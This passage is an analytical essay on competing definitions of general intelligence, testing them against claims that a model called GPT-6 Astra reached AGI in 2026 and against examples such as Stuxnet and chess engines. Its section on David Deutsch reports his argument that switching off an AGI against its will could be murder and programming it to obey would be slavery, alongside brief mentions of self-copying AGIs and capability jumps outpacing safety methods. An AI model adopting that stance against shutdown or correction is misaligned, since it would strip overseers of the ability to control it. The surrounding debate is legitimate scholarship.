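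Hendrycks and colleagues reject money as a measure of generality because a product can generate billions of dollars without being generally intelligent, as the iPhone has. This objection applies fully to the profit clause in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft. It applies less to OpenAI's charter, because outperforming people at most kinds of paid work would require a broad range of abilities.

### The claims of September 2026

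OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called the release the beginning of "the AGI era" and said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". AGI Society, an organisation for researchers in the field, points out that neither man specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence.

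In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the release, Brockman agreed that the definition was unsettled. He praised Alan Turing for avoiding the problem in 1950 by replacing the question of what intelligence is with a test.

Huang had used an odd definition in March. The podcaster Lex Fridman asked him when an AI could start a technology business and build it into one worth $1 billion. Huang answered that this was already possible, adding that Fridman had not said the business must stay that valuable. Kahn reports that in the same conversation Huang put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at zero.

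Both men had something to gain. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February and had supplied the chips that trained Astra. Huang promised 400,000 more in his post. The same day, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for extreme caution and said he expected voluntary slowdowns. The article rightly adds that Huang's financial interest does not make his claim false.

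AGI Society compared Astra with many of the tests that researchers have proposed and found strong evidence on some of them. Astra scored 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and almost perfectly on the ARC-AGI-3 games when it could keep its earlier reasoning. Its results were more mixed on tests closer to office work. It scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests operating a computer, and 41.4 percent on AutomationBench. Those results do not show that Astra outperforms people at most paid work, the standard in OpenAI's charter.

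AGI Society relied on evidence from earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game and for the Lovelace Test, in which a machine has to create something its designers cannot account for. Nobody had directly tested Astra on several other abilities that researchers have proposed. Some of these need a robot. In the Coffee Test, suggested by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a machine has to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen.

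Astra's most impressive results would hardly change its score on Hendrycks and colleagues' test. GPT-5 already had all 10 points for mathematics, so even a perfect score on FrontierMath would add nothing. The ARC puzzles fall under on-the-spot reasoning, where GPT-5 was missing only 3 points. Most of the 43 points GPT-5 lacked were for memory, vision, hearing and speed, and Astra's mathematics and puzzle scores are weak evidence of its abilities in those areas.

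Marcus answered Huang within hours. According to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, he complained that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was trying to settle a scientific question "by corporate fiat". He cited a list of ten tasks from a bet he had made in December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI.

In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus and Brundage agreed that success at eight of the ten tasks would be strong evidence of generality. Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if AI systems succeed at eight by the end of 2027, and Brundage will give $20,000 if they fail. A separate program for each task would not count. Developers may adapt a system to a task, but only with modest resources, such as $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. A panel of judges will decide the outcome.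 The table compares the tasks with AGI Society's headline results for Astra.

| Task | Who can do it | Evidence in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film and explain its plot and characters | Ordinary adults | No direct test |
| Do the same for a new novel | Ordinary adults | No direct test |
| Write engaging short biographies with nothing invented | Ordinary adults | No direct test |
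| Learn almost any new video game within hours | Ordinary adults | Near-perfect play, but only in simple games |
| Write persuasive legal briefs with no invented cases | Experts | No direct test |
| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | Experts | No direct test; 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of smaller computing tasks |
| Write a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize | The most proficient people | No direct test |
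| Write a screenplay worthy of an Oscar | The most proficient people | No direct test |
| Make a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize | The most proficient people | OpenAI disclosed a proposed proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, from a stronger model |
| Turn published proofs into a form a computer can check | The most proficient people | OpenAI used Astra to do this for the proposed Navier–Stokes proof |

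Marcus reportedly thought that Astra met only one or two of the ten tasks, according to an anonymous summary, 0dev's *Jensen Huang Claims AGI Has Arrived Following OpenAI's Astra Release*. The case is strongest for the last task, but the bet's suggested standard there is success on twenty papers out of twenty from different areas of mathematics, and the proposed Navier–Stokes proof is only one result. The proof, which concerns a famous problem about the motion of fluids, is probably also the best evidence for the discovery task. But a different model produced it, so it supports a claim about OpenAI's technology more than Huang's claim about Astra.

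For most of the list, the evidence neither confirmed nor refuted the claim that AGI had arrived. Many of the missing tests would not have been hard to run. A few weeks of testing with a panel of readers of novels, or with lawyers checking citations, would have shown more about Astra's breadth than another mathematics score.

Forrester, a consultancy, objects that several of the ten tasks describe superintelligence. This is largely right if the standard is meant to be an ordinary person. Only six of the tasks are within reach of ordinary adults or experts, so passing eight means succeeding at two or more that stretch the most proficient people alive, which hardly anyone could do. Marcus and Brundage said only that passing would be strong evidence of generality. They did not say that a system that failed must be narrow, though it is easy to read the list that way when Marcus uses it to reject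 a claim of AGI.

### Whether people are the right standard

The comparison with people is vague unless someone specifies which people. Majumdar objects that humans differ in upbringing, education and access to tools, and that nobody has agreed on a set of tasks or a way to combine the results. He calls "human-level" a sociological comparison rather than a definition. Fletcher and Vu Khan ask whether the machine has to match the best person at each task, a random person or the average of humanity. The choice can determine whether a model counts as human-level, since one that writes better than most adults may still write much worse than a good novelist.

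But this vagueness can be reduced. Burnell and colleagues specify a population, a minimum level of education and a percentile, and Hendrycks and colleagues specify the tasks, so anyone who disagrees with these choices can at least see what they are. Brockman and Huang gave their audiences no such details.

The complaint that the standard centres on one species is harder to answer. Majumdar argues that humans are not truly general either, because they evolved and grew up to handle a limited range of tasks. They fail at large-scale arithmetic, which is trivial for a machine. A list drawn from tests of humans also leaves out anything no human can do. A program that read a million documents overnight and remembered every one could score at most 10 points for storage, the same as a person with a good memory.

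A machine could therefore be very dangerous with a modest score, and it would be a misuse of the scale to treat 100 percent as the point where the danger begins. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that a machine with a modest score could be very dangerous, and they list several kinds of AI that might arrive before or after AGI. One could design and carry out complex attacks on power grids and financial systems, and another could engineer a pathogen that could cause a pandemic.

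Other critics distrust the whole effort to define AGI. In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025) argue that the definitions mainly suit the people and companies trying to build it, and that vague promises about AGI help them avoid accountability. The events of September support the claim about accountability quite well. The claim about definitions fits OpenAI's profit clause much better than it fits a test on which OpenAI's best model at the time scored 57 percent. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that high benchmark scores are easily confused with real-world flexibility. That is a reason for better tests, such as having a system do an unfamiliar job for a month, but not a reason against using people as the comparison.

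The best defence of the human standard is that people know what it means in practice, as they would not with a score of 0.3 on Legg and Hutter's scale. Hendrycks and colleagues call humans the only existing example of general intelligence, and Legg has called matching what people can typically do the "natural minimum bar". If a machine can do whatever a competent adult can do at a desk, an employer knows roughly which jobs it could take, and a government knows roughly what a criminal could ask of it. The machine could also help to design better machines, an ability that Good's intelligence explosion depends on.

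This defence works much better for a system that matches the full human range of abilities than for one that matches only part of it. Usefulness is not proportional to the number of abilities. A person with half of the usual ones may be unable to hold a job, while a program with only one can be worth a great deal of money. An overall score such as 57 percent therefore has little practical meaning without the scores for each ability, and Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing both.

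### Two narrow programs on the human profile

Stuxnet would score zero in all ten of Hendrycks and colleagues' domains because it cannot read or hear a question, so it could not attempt any of the tasks. Its speed would not earn it any points either, because the test measures how quickly a system does what the tester asks.

The chess engine Stockfish would do no better. It plans many moves ahead, and planning is on the list, but the example there is a two-week trip to three European cities with a friend to meet in one of them. Stockfish has no way to represent a flight or a friend. A pocket calculator might score a point higher than both programs if someone typed in the sums, since quick arithmetic is worth 1 percent of the test.

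Neither Stockfish nor a worm that breaks centrifuges counts as generally intelligent by the other human standards. The Levels of AGI grid classes Stockfish as narrow. The worm might belong with the simple rule-based programs at the Emerging level of the narrow column, or it might not count as AI at all. OpenAI's charter would exclude both programs, because playing chess and breaking centrifuges are a tiny part of the work people pay for. The g factor cannot rank either program, since it describes how people differ from one another.

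Legg and Hutter's measure could not be used to work out how far below people a worm ranks, but on this profile the gap is the full 100 points. A virus would therefore be very hard to mistake for a near-human reasoner. Good's 1976 remark about chess looks worse here than under any definition discussed so far, because chess is not among the ten domains and a program could become world champion while scoring 0 out of 100.

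## General intelligence as the ability to create explanations

David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and a pioneer of quantum computing, thinks general intelligence is the ability to create explanations, and that a system either has this ability in full or lacks it completely. Most of the definitions so far give a worm or a chess engine a very low score, but Deutsch thinks it is a mistake to score them at all. He makes this argument in his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) and in two essays, "Creative Blocks" (abridged version published by the Oxford Martin School, 2012) and *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019). If he is right, early writers on AI risk made a serious error by putting worms and people on one scale, even though they put the worms near the bottom.

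### Guesses and criticism

Deutsch takes his theory of knowledge from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that people guess at an explanation, look for what is wrong with it and keep what survives, rather than deriving theories from observations. *Book Review*, a summary of Deutsch's book on the online forum LessWrong, repeats his example of the calendar. Someone born in the twentieth century had seen the date on thousands of days, always with a year that began with 19, but was not surprised when the year changed to 2000. That person knew how calendars work, so they could explain the pattern and tell when it would end.

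A good explanation accounts for what people see and is hard to vary. Its details depend on each other, so changing one spoils the rest. The theory that eating a kilogram of grass cures a cold can be tested, but it isn't worth testing, because it doesn't explain why grass would work or why the dose is one kilogram and not two.

On this account, even copying somebody takes creativity. A child who watches an adult cut a groove in wood and gather dry kindling has to guess what the adult is trying to do. Deutsch argues that Bayesian updating cannot produce this guess, because it only adjusts the probabilities of existing ideas as evidence comes in.

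### The jump to universality

Deutsch bases his claim that this ability is all or nothing on a comparison with number systems. In Roman numerals with no symbol above M (1,000), writing a million takes a thousand Ms. Adding a new symbol would only postpone the problem to larger numbers. In our current system, a digit's value depends on its position, so a million takes seven digits and ten symbols are enough for every whole number. A modest change in the rules extended the system from some numbers to all of them, which Deutsch calls a jump to universality. A review of the book on the website Fourmilab gives the alphabet as another example, since a phonetic alphabet can spell words that nobody has yet spoken.

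Computers made the same jump. A machine with the right small set of basic operations can imitate any other computer, given enough time and memory. Deutsch thinks universality also requires a way to correct errors. If an analogue recording is copied from one tape to the next and loses 1 percent of the signal each time, about 37 percent remains after a hundred copies. A digital copier restores each symbol to the nearest permitted one, so small errors don't build up.

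Deutsch believes that human thought is universal too. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel (*David Deutsch*, Dwarkesh Podcast), he argues that the brain is a universal computer, so only speed and memory limit the programs it can run, and technology can extend both. He also argues that explaining is a general procedure, unlike the fixed skills of other animals. On this view, no idea is beyond people in the way that trigonometry is beyond a chimpanzee. An AGI could think faster than people, but they could in principle understand any thought it had.

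Patel raised the case of a cat that opens a door by climbing onto a countertop and jumping at the handle, which looks like a guess followed by a test. Deutsch replied that the cat's genes contain a very sophisticated program for coping with surroundings it has never seen. He said a wolf can chase a rabbit through an unfamiliar forest but can't tell a story about the chase. His reply may be true, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because one could attribute almost anything clever an animal does to its genes.

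### Why better programs may be no closer to AGI

For most programs, a customer can say in advance what counts as a correct output. A temperature converter, for example, has to give 212 degrees Fahrenheit for 100 degrees Celsius. In the full version of "Creative Blocks", Deutsch imagines commissioning a program to explain dark matter. A customer who could list the acceptable explanations would already have created them. Deutsch concludes that an AGI differs in kind from every other program, and that nobody can build one by improving what existing programs do.

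Deutsch's main example is chess engines. He says that every improvement since Alan Turing's first design in 1948 has come from confining the program's attention more tightly to moves likely to lead to checkmate. An AGI would have to be able to think the thoughts that this process removes, so it might decide not to win, play for the most interesting position, or invent a different game. In his view, progress in chess programs therefore takes them, if anything, further from general intelligence. This goes beyond the charge of a first-step fallacy, which is the mistake of treating success on a limited task as a first step on a continuous path to general intelligence.

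In "Creative Blocks", Deutsch reasons that people can create explanations and apes cannot, so the difference must lie in the small part of our DNA that we don't share with chimpanzees. A single idea might therefore be all that is missing, so he doesn't conclude that AGI must be far off. Readers on LessWrong objected that this shows only how little one would have to add to a chimpanzee, and nobody knows how to build a chimpanzee. But if Deutsch is right, his argument shouldn't reassure anyone worried about AI risk, because general intelligence could arrive suddenly and nobody could predict it from the record of narrow programs.

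### An AGI as a person

Deutsch uses the word "person" for anything that can create explanations, whatever its body is made of. An AGI would be a person, so switching it off against its will could be murder, and programming it to obey would be slavery.

He therefore rejects the fear of a machine that turns the planet into paperclips because someone told it to make them. Such a machine would combine a chess engine's fixed goal with a person's inventiveness, which he thinks are incompatible. He argues that a mind unable to question its goal could not consider many ideas, so it would cope badly with unforeseen difficulties. A machine inventive enough to get around any difficulty could also ask whether it wanted paperclips. Defenders of the orthogonality thesis think an inventive mind can have a fixed goal, and much of the argument about AI risk depends on who is right.

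Deutsch writes that AGIs "could be very dangerous—exactly as humans are", and that the remedy is to give them full rights and a place in an open society. He dismisses the worry about faster hardware, arguing that the same technology would speed up human thought. This is the weakest part of his case. Patel doubted that anyone could expand a brain's speed and memory so easily, and a program can move to a faster computer long before a surgeon can do anything similar for a person.

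Copying raises a similar problem. In 2012 Deutsch imagined a rogue programmer creating billions of AGI people. In 2019 he pointed out that an AGI would have to share its hardware with its copies. That would slow an AGI down, but it would not stop one with plenty of money from copying itself. A million copies of one hostile person would be a grave danger even if none of them could think anything a human could not.

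### Creativity as search

The most direct reply from readers on LessWrong was that creativity is just search, guided by experience of similar problems. A program could generate hypotheses, work out what each one implies, compare the results with existing data and suggest new experiments. Doing this at random would be hopelessly slow, but making it faster is an engineering problem. Solomonoff induction is a mathematical ideal of such a search. It considers every hypothesis a computer can express and gives simpler ones more weight, much as Legg and Hutter's formula does with environments. It could handle the calendar example, because a learner that had seen the years from 1900 to 1999, as well as other numbers, could work out that 2000 comes next.

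Deutsch agrees that the quest for understanding is a search through a space of ideas, but he says that this search has no predetermined objective. People change their minds about what they are looking for as they go, and their standards for a good answer are also guesses that they can improve. A program could presumably search for better objectives too, but it would need a way to judge which were better, and Deutsch thinks nobody can write that down in advance. He and these readers disagree about whether a fixed test of success, applied to enough guesses, can lead to ideas that the author of the test did not have.

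Other readers questioned universality itself. In *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, another LessWrong discussion, a commenter points out that a universal computer needs unlimited memory, which no brain has. If some ideas are too big to fit in a brain, the limit on memory also limits what a person can understand. Another commenter says that computing something is different from understanding it. With an endless notebook and endless time, the commenter could calculate an enormous number step by step and still be unable to say anything about the result. Outside hardware would help with the calculation, but the understanding might belong to the person and the notebook together.

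A commenter on *Book Review* asks why a limited explainer could not exist. People vary a great deal in what they can explain, and many cannot follow relativity even when taught it. Deutsch told Patel that, except in cases of brain damage, such differences come mostly from culture and from what people want to learn. He offered little evidence for this, and Patel's example of identical twins raised apart who still have similar IQs counts against it.

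### A formal version

Thomas (2025), in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I*, turns Deutsch's ideas into formal definitions that better account for differences between people. Thomas defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system creates explanatory knowledge, and an AGI as a non-biological system that can keep creating and improving such knowledge, limited only by the laws of physics. Intelligence therefore comes in degrees but generality does not, so two people can both be general even if one needs a year to reach an explanation that the other finds in an afternoon. Thomas distinguishes both from competence, the ability to use explanations, and thinks many AI systems have a lot of competence but little intelligence.

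One of the paper's arguments is that a learner that only watches cannot always tell cause from effect. Suppose two lights, X and Y, are each on half the time and match 80 percent of the time. If X controls Y, switching X on by hand will make Y come on 80 percent of the time. If Y controls X, switching X on will not affect Y, which will still be on half the time. Records of the lights look the same in both cases, so the learner has to guess at a mechanism and then test the guess by switching a light itself.

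Thomas also argues that a language model can never go beyond the procedures its design allows. A pocket calculator follows one fixed procedure, whereas a language model has an enormous number of possible ones, but its structure, its vocabulary and the length of text it can handle determine all of them in advance. Training selects one of these procedures and never adds a new one. In what Thomas calls "borrowed intelligence", the model may look creative in conversation because the person supplies the guesses and the criticism, then keeps the successful exchanges and forgets the rest.

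The argument about fixed families seems as if it would also rule out people. A brain has a fixed number of cells and a limited range of possible states, yet Thomas counts people as general. Generality depends on whether a system can reach new ideas within its range, and the size of the family doesn't settle that. The argument about watching is sound, but it applies less to models that act. The agents that played the ARC-AGI-3 games tested their guesses about the rules by trying moves and kept notes on the results. Thomas accepts that external memory changes what a model can represent.

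### The mathematics of 2026

Mathematics is a good test of whether AI can create anything new, because a proof of an open problem cannot have been in the training data. The test is also fair to Deutsch, who lists knowing why there are infinitely many prime numbers among the achievements of the human brain, which suggests he accepts that some proofs explain things.

On 6 October OpenAI released 372 results on open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that they came from about 4,000 problems OpenAI had given to a model. On 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, resolved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems, or people with heavy help from them, had solved dozens of open problems within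 a few months.

Leech and colleagues count only 78 counterexamples among OpenAI's 372 results, or 21 percent, and describe most of the results as general proofs. This makes it less likely that the model simply tried cases until one failed.

Deutsch could reply that this is still like chess, because the search had a fixed objective. People chose the statement to prove, and a computer can check whether each step follows. Frank (2026), in *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?*, similarly says that people gave the machines both the problems and the history of earlier work on them. According to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), people still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies.

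That reply explains where the problems came from, but not where the proofs came from. Whoever wrote down the Riemann hypothesis specified what a proof had to establish without knowing how to establish it. Deutsch's dark matter example assumes that specifying the answer means already having it. That is false in mathematics, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson credits OpenAI's papers with "clever new ideas" that mathematicians could put to other uses, some of which he expects to be practical (Aaronson 2026, *The Mathocalypse*). If the ideas are new and people can build on them, at least some of the proofs are probably explanations in Deutsch's sense.

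The objection that the intelligence was borrowed from people is stronger against the Riemann proof, where a mathematician worked closely with the models, than against OpenAI's results. Each of those results took about three hours of ordinary computing, and OpenAI posed 4,000 problems, so it had little time to guide the work on each one. But it published its prompts for only ten of them, so outsiders can't say exactly how much help the model had.

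There is much less evidence about AI's ability to choose problems. Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, has said that OpenAI's model Astra lacks a creative spark. If he means that it hasn't opened up a new field or asked a question that others want to pursue, the results of 2026 don't refute him, since they mostly answer questions that people had already asked. A colleague of Olle Häggström went further, arguing that AI cannot be creative because it has never come up with a question as good as the Riemann hypothesis. Häggström (2026) replies in *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine* that a problem takes years to gain such prestige, while the best models have been doing research-level mathematics for less than a year. A fairer test would be to let a model choose its own problems and ask mathematicians, without telling them the source, which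 were worth solving.

In September 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked Deutsch whether a future GPT-8 would count as an AGI if it worked out quantum gravity and could tell the story of how it did so. Deutsch answered "I think it would, yes," according to SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports that the story had to include why the model picked that problem, because he thinks human thinking is mainly about choosing motivations. VentureBeat lists a candidate framework for quantizing gravity among the results that AI helped to produce in November 2026. A candidate framework falls short of a solution, and a model that works on a problem because someone asked it to does not have the kind of story Deutsch requires.

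The mathematics is still a problem for his theory, which implies either that none of these proofs contains a new explanation or that the systems behind them are already persons, with the full human range. Neither seems right. More plausibly, creativity has parts, and a machine can be very good at finding explanations for other people's problems before it is any good at finding problems. If so, mathematical progress could stall even when AI is far better than people at mathematics, a future that Litt (2026) imagines but does not predict in *The End of Mathematics*.

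### The worm and the chess engine

Stuxnet never guessed at anything, so on Deutsch's view it has no general intelligence, and neither would a far more elaborate worm. Patel asked him about a hypothetical narrow program that made its owner a trillion dollars on the stock market. Deutsch answered that the value would lie in the owner's idea about how to search for trades, just as the value of the paperclip lay in the idea of it. By the same reasoning, the creativity in the attack on Natanz belonged entirely to the people who planned it.

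Under Thomas's definitions, computer worms and minds both contain knowledge, which is information that helps to keep itself in existence, for instance by getting itself copied. A worm's code does this extremely well, and so do a cockroach's genes. But neither explains anything, so the definitions would place both the worms and the cockroaches compared at the Asilomar meeting outside general intelligence. Yampolskiy's "very low capability" would be more than an inaccurate score, because it credits worms with a small amount of an ability they don't have.

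A chess engine also lacks general intelligence in this sense, however well it plays, because its strength comes from narrowing what the program can consider. An engine that abandoned a winning position because it found another one more amusing would be better evidence of general intelligence than an engine that never lost.

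## Whether there is one general ability at all

The definitions so far all assume that general intelligence exists, whether it comes in degrees or, as Deutsch thinks, is all or nothing. Some critics of the early AI-risk arguments doubt that it exists, because they think a mind is a collection of separate abilities with nothing general behind them. If they are right, the early writers were mistaken to believe in general intelligence at all, so they can't have underestimated it.

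### Minds as collections of tools

Nick Szabo, a computer scientist known for his early work on digital money, made this case in 2011. He pointed out that modern economies depend on extreme specialisation, and that engineers had been moving human intelligence into machines one piece at a time for centuries, starting with arithmetic, then logic, accounting and typesetting. Each piece improved very quickly for a while, but intelligence in general did not. Szabo expected AI to continue this way, producing many machines that were each very good at one task and very bad at everything else. Even if someone built a general intelligence, he thought, specialised machines would easily outcompete it in the market.

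Szabo also had a technical reason. The learning programs he had worked with tried many designs and kept the best, so they needed an accurate simulation to test the designs in. Engineers can simulate an electric circuit well, but not most of the real world. He therefore expected fast progress in a few areas and slow progress elsewhere.

The division of labour among people shows only that general learners do well to specialise, so the economic argument doesn't establish that specialised minds beat general ones. Dentists and plumbers are specialists, but they have the same kind of brain, and most of them could have learned the other trade. One of Szabo's readers added that Google wanted to answer any question a user asked, so there was obviously demand for a general service.

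The economist Robin Hanson took a similar view in his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky about how suddenly AI might improve. He thought a mind was a large collection of tools and knowledge, so becoming more capable mostly meant acquiring more of them. If so, no single insight would let one team's machine race ahead of everyone else's. Yudkowsky thought a machine with the right general ability could improve itself without waiting for the rest of the economy. Much of their disagreement about speed was about whether such an ability exists.

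Stuart Armstrong, who worked on AI risk at Oxford, raised the same doubt from the other side of the debate in a 2014 forum post, *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*. He wrote that AI researchers had been expecting general intelligence since 1956, but had got programs that won at chess and the quiz show Jeopardy! without it. He thought this should make people somewhat less confident that general intelligence was feasible.

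Armstrong illustrated the idea with an imaginary mind that has three abilities, social, spatial and scientific, each scored from 0 to 100. Its power is the product of the three scores, so a very low score in one greatly reduces its power. He then supposed that the first three designs below were equally hard to build.

| Design | Social | Spatial | Scientific | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1,000 |
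| In between | 20 | 20 | 5 | 2,000 |
| Specialist | 100 | 5 | 5 | 2,500 |
| Two specialists, badly joined | 21 | 21 | 5 | 2,205 |

The specialist wins, even though the formula favours balance. Joining a social specialist to a spatial one doesn't help, because Armstrong assumed that different kinds of intelligence combine badly. If they combined perfectly, the pair would score 100, 100 and 5, which multiply to a power of 50,000. The result therefore depends on made-up numbers, as he intended. He wanted to show that the most dangerous AI might have minimal general intelligence and an overwhelming advantage in one area. He still believed general intelligence was possible and deserved the most worry.

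In the discussion, Wei Dai asked why evolution had not produced many species specialised in jobs such as chemical engineering, if specialists are so much easier to produce. Instead, one species learned to do thousands of jobs. Armstrong replied that a little understanding and planning may achieve a lot. On that view, human success shows that some generality is valuable, but not that much more of it would bring much greater power.

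### What the no-free-lunch theorem rules out

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues make a more mathematical case against generality in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). One co-author is Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI. They argue that even people are specialists who cannot see their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human chess player ever, is good only by human standards, since it is not particularly hard to write a program that plays far better.

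Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to give up AGI as a goal and aim for "superhuman adaptable intelligence". A system with this ability could learn to outdo people at anything important they do, and could also do useful things that people cannot. Progress would be measured by how quickly the system learns new tasks. This is close to what Chollet means by general intelligence, so part of the dispute is about the word "general". They also complain that some rival definitions require an endless list of tests, but their own standard of "anything important" seems to need a long list too.

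Their claim that specialists must win rests partly on the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. Imagine a search for the best of a limited number of options, where a method tries one option after another and never repeats itself. For any two methods, a₁ and a₂, the theorem states:

Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂), added up over every possible problem f

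- f is a problem, meaning one way of assigning a value to every option.
- m is the number of options the method has tried.
- d is the list of values it has found.
- P is the probability of finding that list.

Across the full set of problems, all methods get the same results with the same frequency, so a clever search does no better overall than a random one.

In a simple guessing game, a machine produces four digits, each 0 or 1, and a player sees the first three and guesses the fourth. After seeing 000, a player who expects the pattern to continue will be right about 0000 and wrong about 0001, and a player who expects the opposite will get the reverse result. Over all 16 possible sequences, each player is right eight times, and no strategy does better.

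The result depends on counting every sequence equally. If 0000 comes up nine times as often as 0001, the player who expects patterns to continue will be right 90 percent of the time after seeing 000. Most of the problems in the theorem's sum have no pattern to find. Fewer than one in 500 strings of zeros and ones can come from a program even ten bits shorter than the string. A world without patterns would have no seasons, lasting objects or laws of physics, and nobody could learn anything useful in it. In our world, what happened yesterday is a good guide to tomorrow, and methods that exploit this can work on a vast range of problems. The theorem shows only that no method can succeed in every conceivable world, so one could still succeed broadly in ours.

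Armstrong had already called such theorems "uninteresting", because we only need intelligences that do well in most environments. That is right if "most" means most of the environments we are likely to meet, but the theorem also rules out an intelligence that does well on most of the problems it sums over.

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue from limited resources. If a system divides a fixed amount of energy among more and more tasks, each task's share approaches zero, so a specialist should outperform a generalist. But this assumes that the tasks have nothing in common. Suppose ten tasks each take 10 units of effort to learn, and 7 of those units go to groundwork that all ten share, such as learning to read. A generalist does the groundwork only once, so it can learn all ten tasks with 37 units. A specialist needs only 10 units for its one task, but ten specialists together need 100, nearly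 three times as much as the generalist.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered LeCun in 2025, according to Goldfeder and colleagues, by accusing him of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, meaning success in every computable environment. Hassabis said brains "are in fact extremely general", because they could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. This is close to Deutsch's claim that human thought is universal. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real people have little time, memory or attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

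They are right that people can solve only a sliver of all possible problems, but this matters less than it sounds, because nearly all the others are patternless and could be solved only by luck. Hassabis's argument is also weak, since an ordinary laptop could compute anything too, given enough time and memory, and few people would call it generally intelligent. His working definition of AGI is more modest. He means a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind, and he now expects one in two to three years, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), a Chinese news report.

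### Breadth without a single scale

A more moderate view is that breadth is real but nobody can sum it up in one number. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) define general intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments. It comes in degrees, but there are many goals and environments and no natural way to decide how much each should count.

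Changing the weights given to different tasks can reverse the ranking of two systems, as it can on Legg and Hutter's measure. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that another, equally plausible set of weights will always give a very different answer. Using human abilities as the standard only hides the choice of weights. They note that people would do badly on a test set by dolphins.

They expect AI to be "strange intelligence", with superhuman ability in some areas, subhuman in others, and occasional errors that few people would make. Silly mistakes and very high IQ test scores are therefore both poor evidence of whether a system has general intelligence.

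Chilson and Schwitzgebel still accept that chess machines are narrower than people by almost any plausible measure, and the same is surely true of Stuxnet. Comparisons are more arbitrary between systems that each have extensive strengths and weaknesses, such as a language model and a person. The early writers could therefore safely rank computer worms and chess engines far below people, but they had less reason to expect AI to move up a single scale from there, through the human level, to superintelligence.

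Chilson and Schwitzgebel also point out that intelligence can't grow exponentially unless there is a scale for it to grow on. This is a fair objection to charts that show intelligence as a single line rising past the human level. It is a weaker objection to Good's argument for an intelligence explosion, which requires only that machines keep getting better at designing machines.

### Humans and chimpanzees

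Yudkowsky's main evidence for general intelligence comes from comparing species. Bees and beavers build by instinct, but a person can look at a hive and a dam and imagine a huge dam with a honeycomb structure. People can also prove theorems and send probes to other planets, although evolution never selected their ancestors for either. Yet they share about 95 percent of their DNA with chimpanzees and have brains only about three times as large.

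People are better than chimpanzees at many jobs that look unrelated, from sailing ships to forging iron. If these jobs required entirely separate abilities, it would be a remarkable coincidence for one species to have gained all of them at once. Yudkowsky concludes that the jobs must share much of their mental work, even if the overlap isn't obvious. He compares a person who denies this to someone who thinks driving red cars and driving blue cars are different skills.

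He does not claim that everything is connected in this way. Programs learned to play superhuman Go without general intelligence, and some mathematical puzzles can be solved only by a program that already contains the answer. He claims that people are much more general than chimpanzees, which leaves room for machines much more general than people.

The g factor is mostly irrelevant here because it concerns differences between people. Yudkowsky says that someone trying to build the first flying machine should ask how birds fly at all, rather than why some pigeons fly a little better than others.

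The ability to absorb a culture is a good candidate for a general ability, because it seems to work for almost any subject. Chimpanzees must largely lack it, since those that grow up among people don't become sailors or blacksmiths. The objection that people owe their achievements to culture does weaken the case for an enormous gap between individual minds. Nobody raised alone on an island would build a space probe, and humans lived for many thousands of years without building anything like one. Armstrong made a similar point to Wei Dai when he said that human power came from building on the past.

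A commenter on Armstrong's post suggested how this could fit with Szabo and Hanson's picture. The closest thing to a general intelligence might be a part of the mind that acquires skills and produces a new specialised tool for each subject. An adult's mind would then contain many separate tools, but one general ability would have made most of them.

### Generality as a threshold

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about making advanced AI safe, went further in 2023, arguing that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it. Ruthenis starts from Turing-completeness, the technical name for the universality of computers, which Deutsch also uses as a model. A machine that is not quite Turing-complete cannot become so by running faster.

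Ruthenis thinks minds are similar. A general mind must be able to build a mental model of anything, including things unlike any it has met, and to plan with any model it builds. People can do both. Someone who hears the rules of a new board game can work out a strategy before making a move, whereas Ruthenis thinks animals have to learn by trial and error. A system that could build new models but not plan with them would gain little. Once it could do both, its abilities could jump, and safety methods that had worked on earlier systems might fail.

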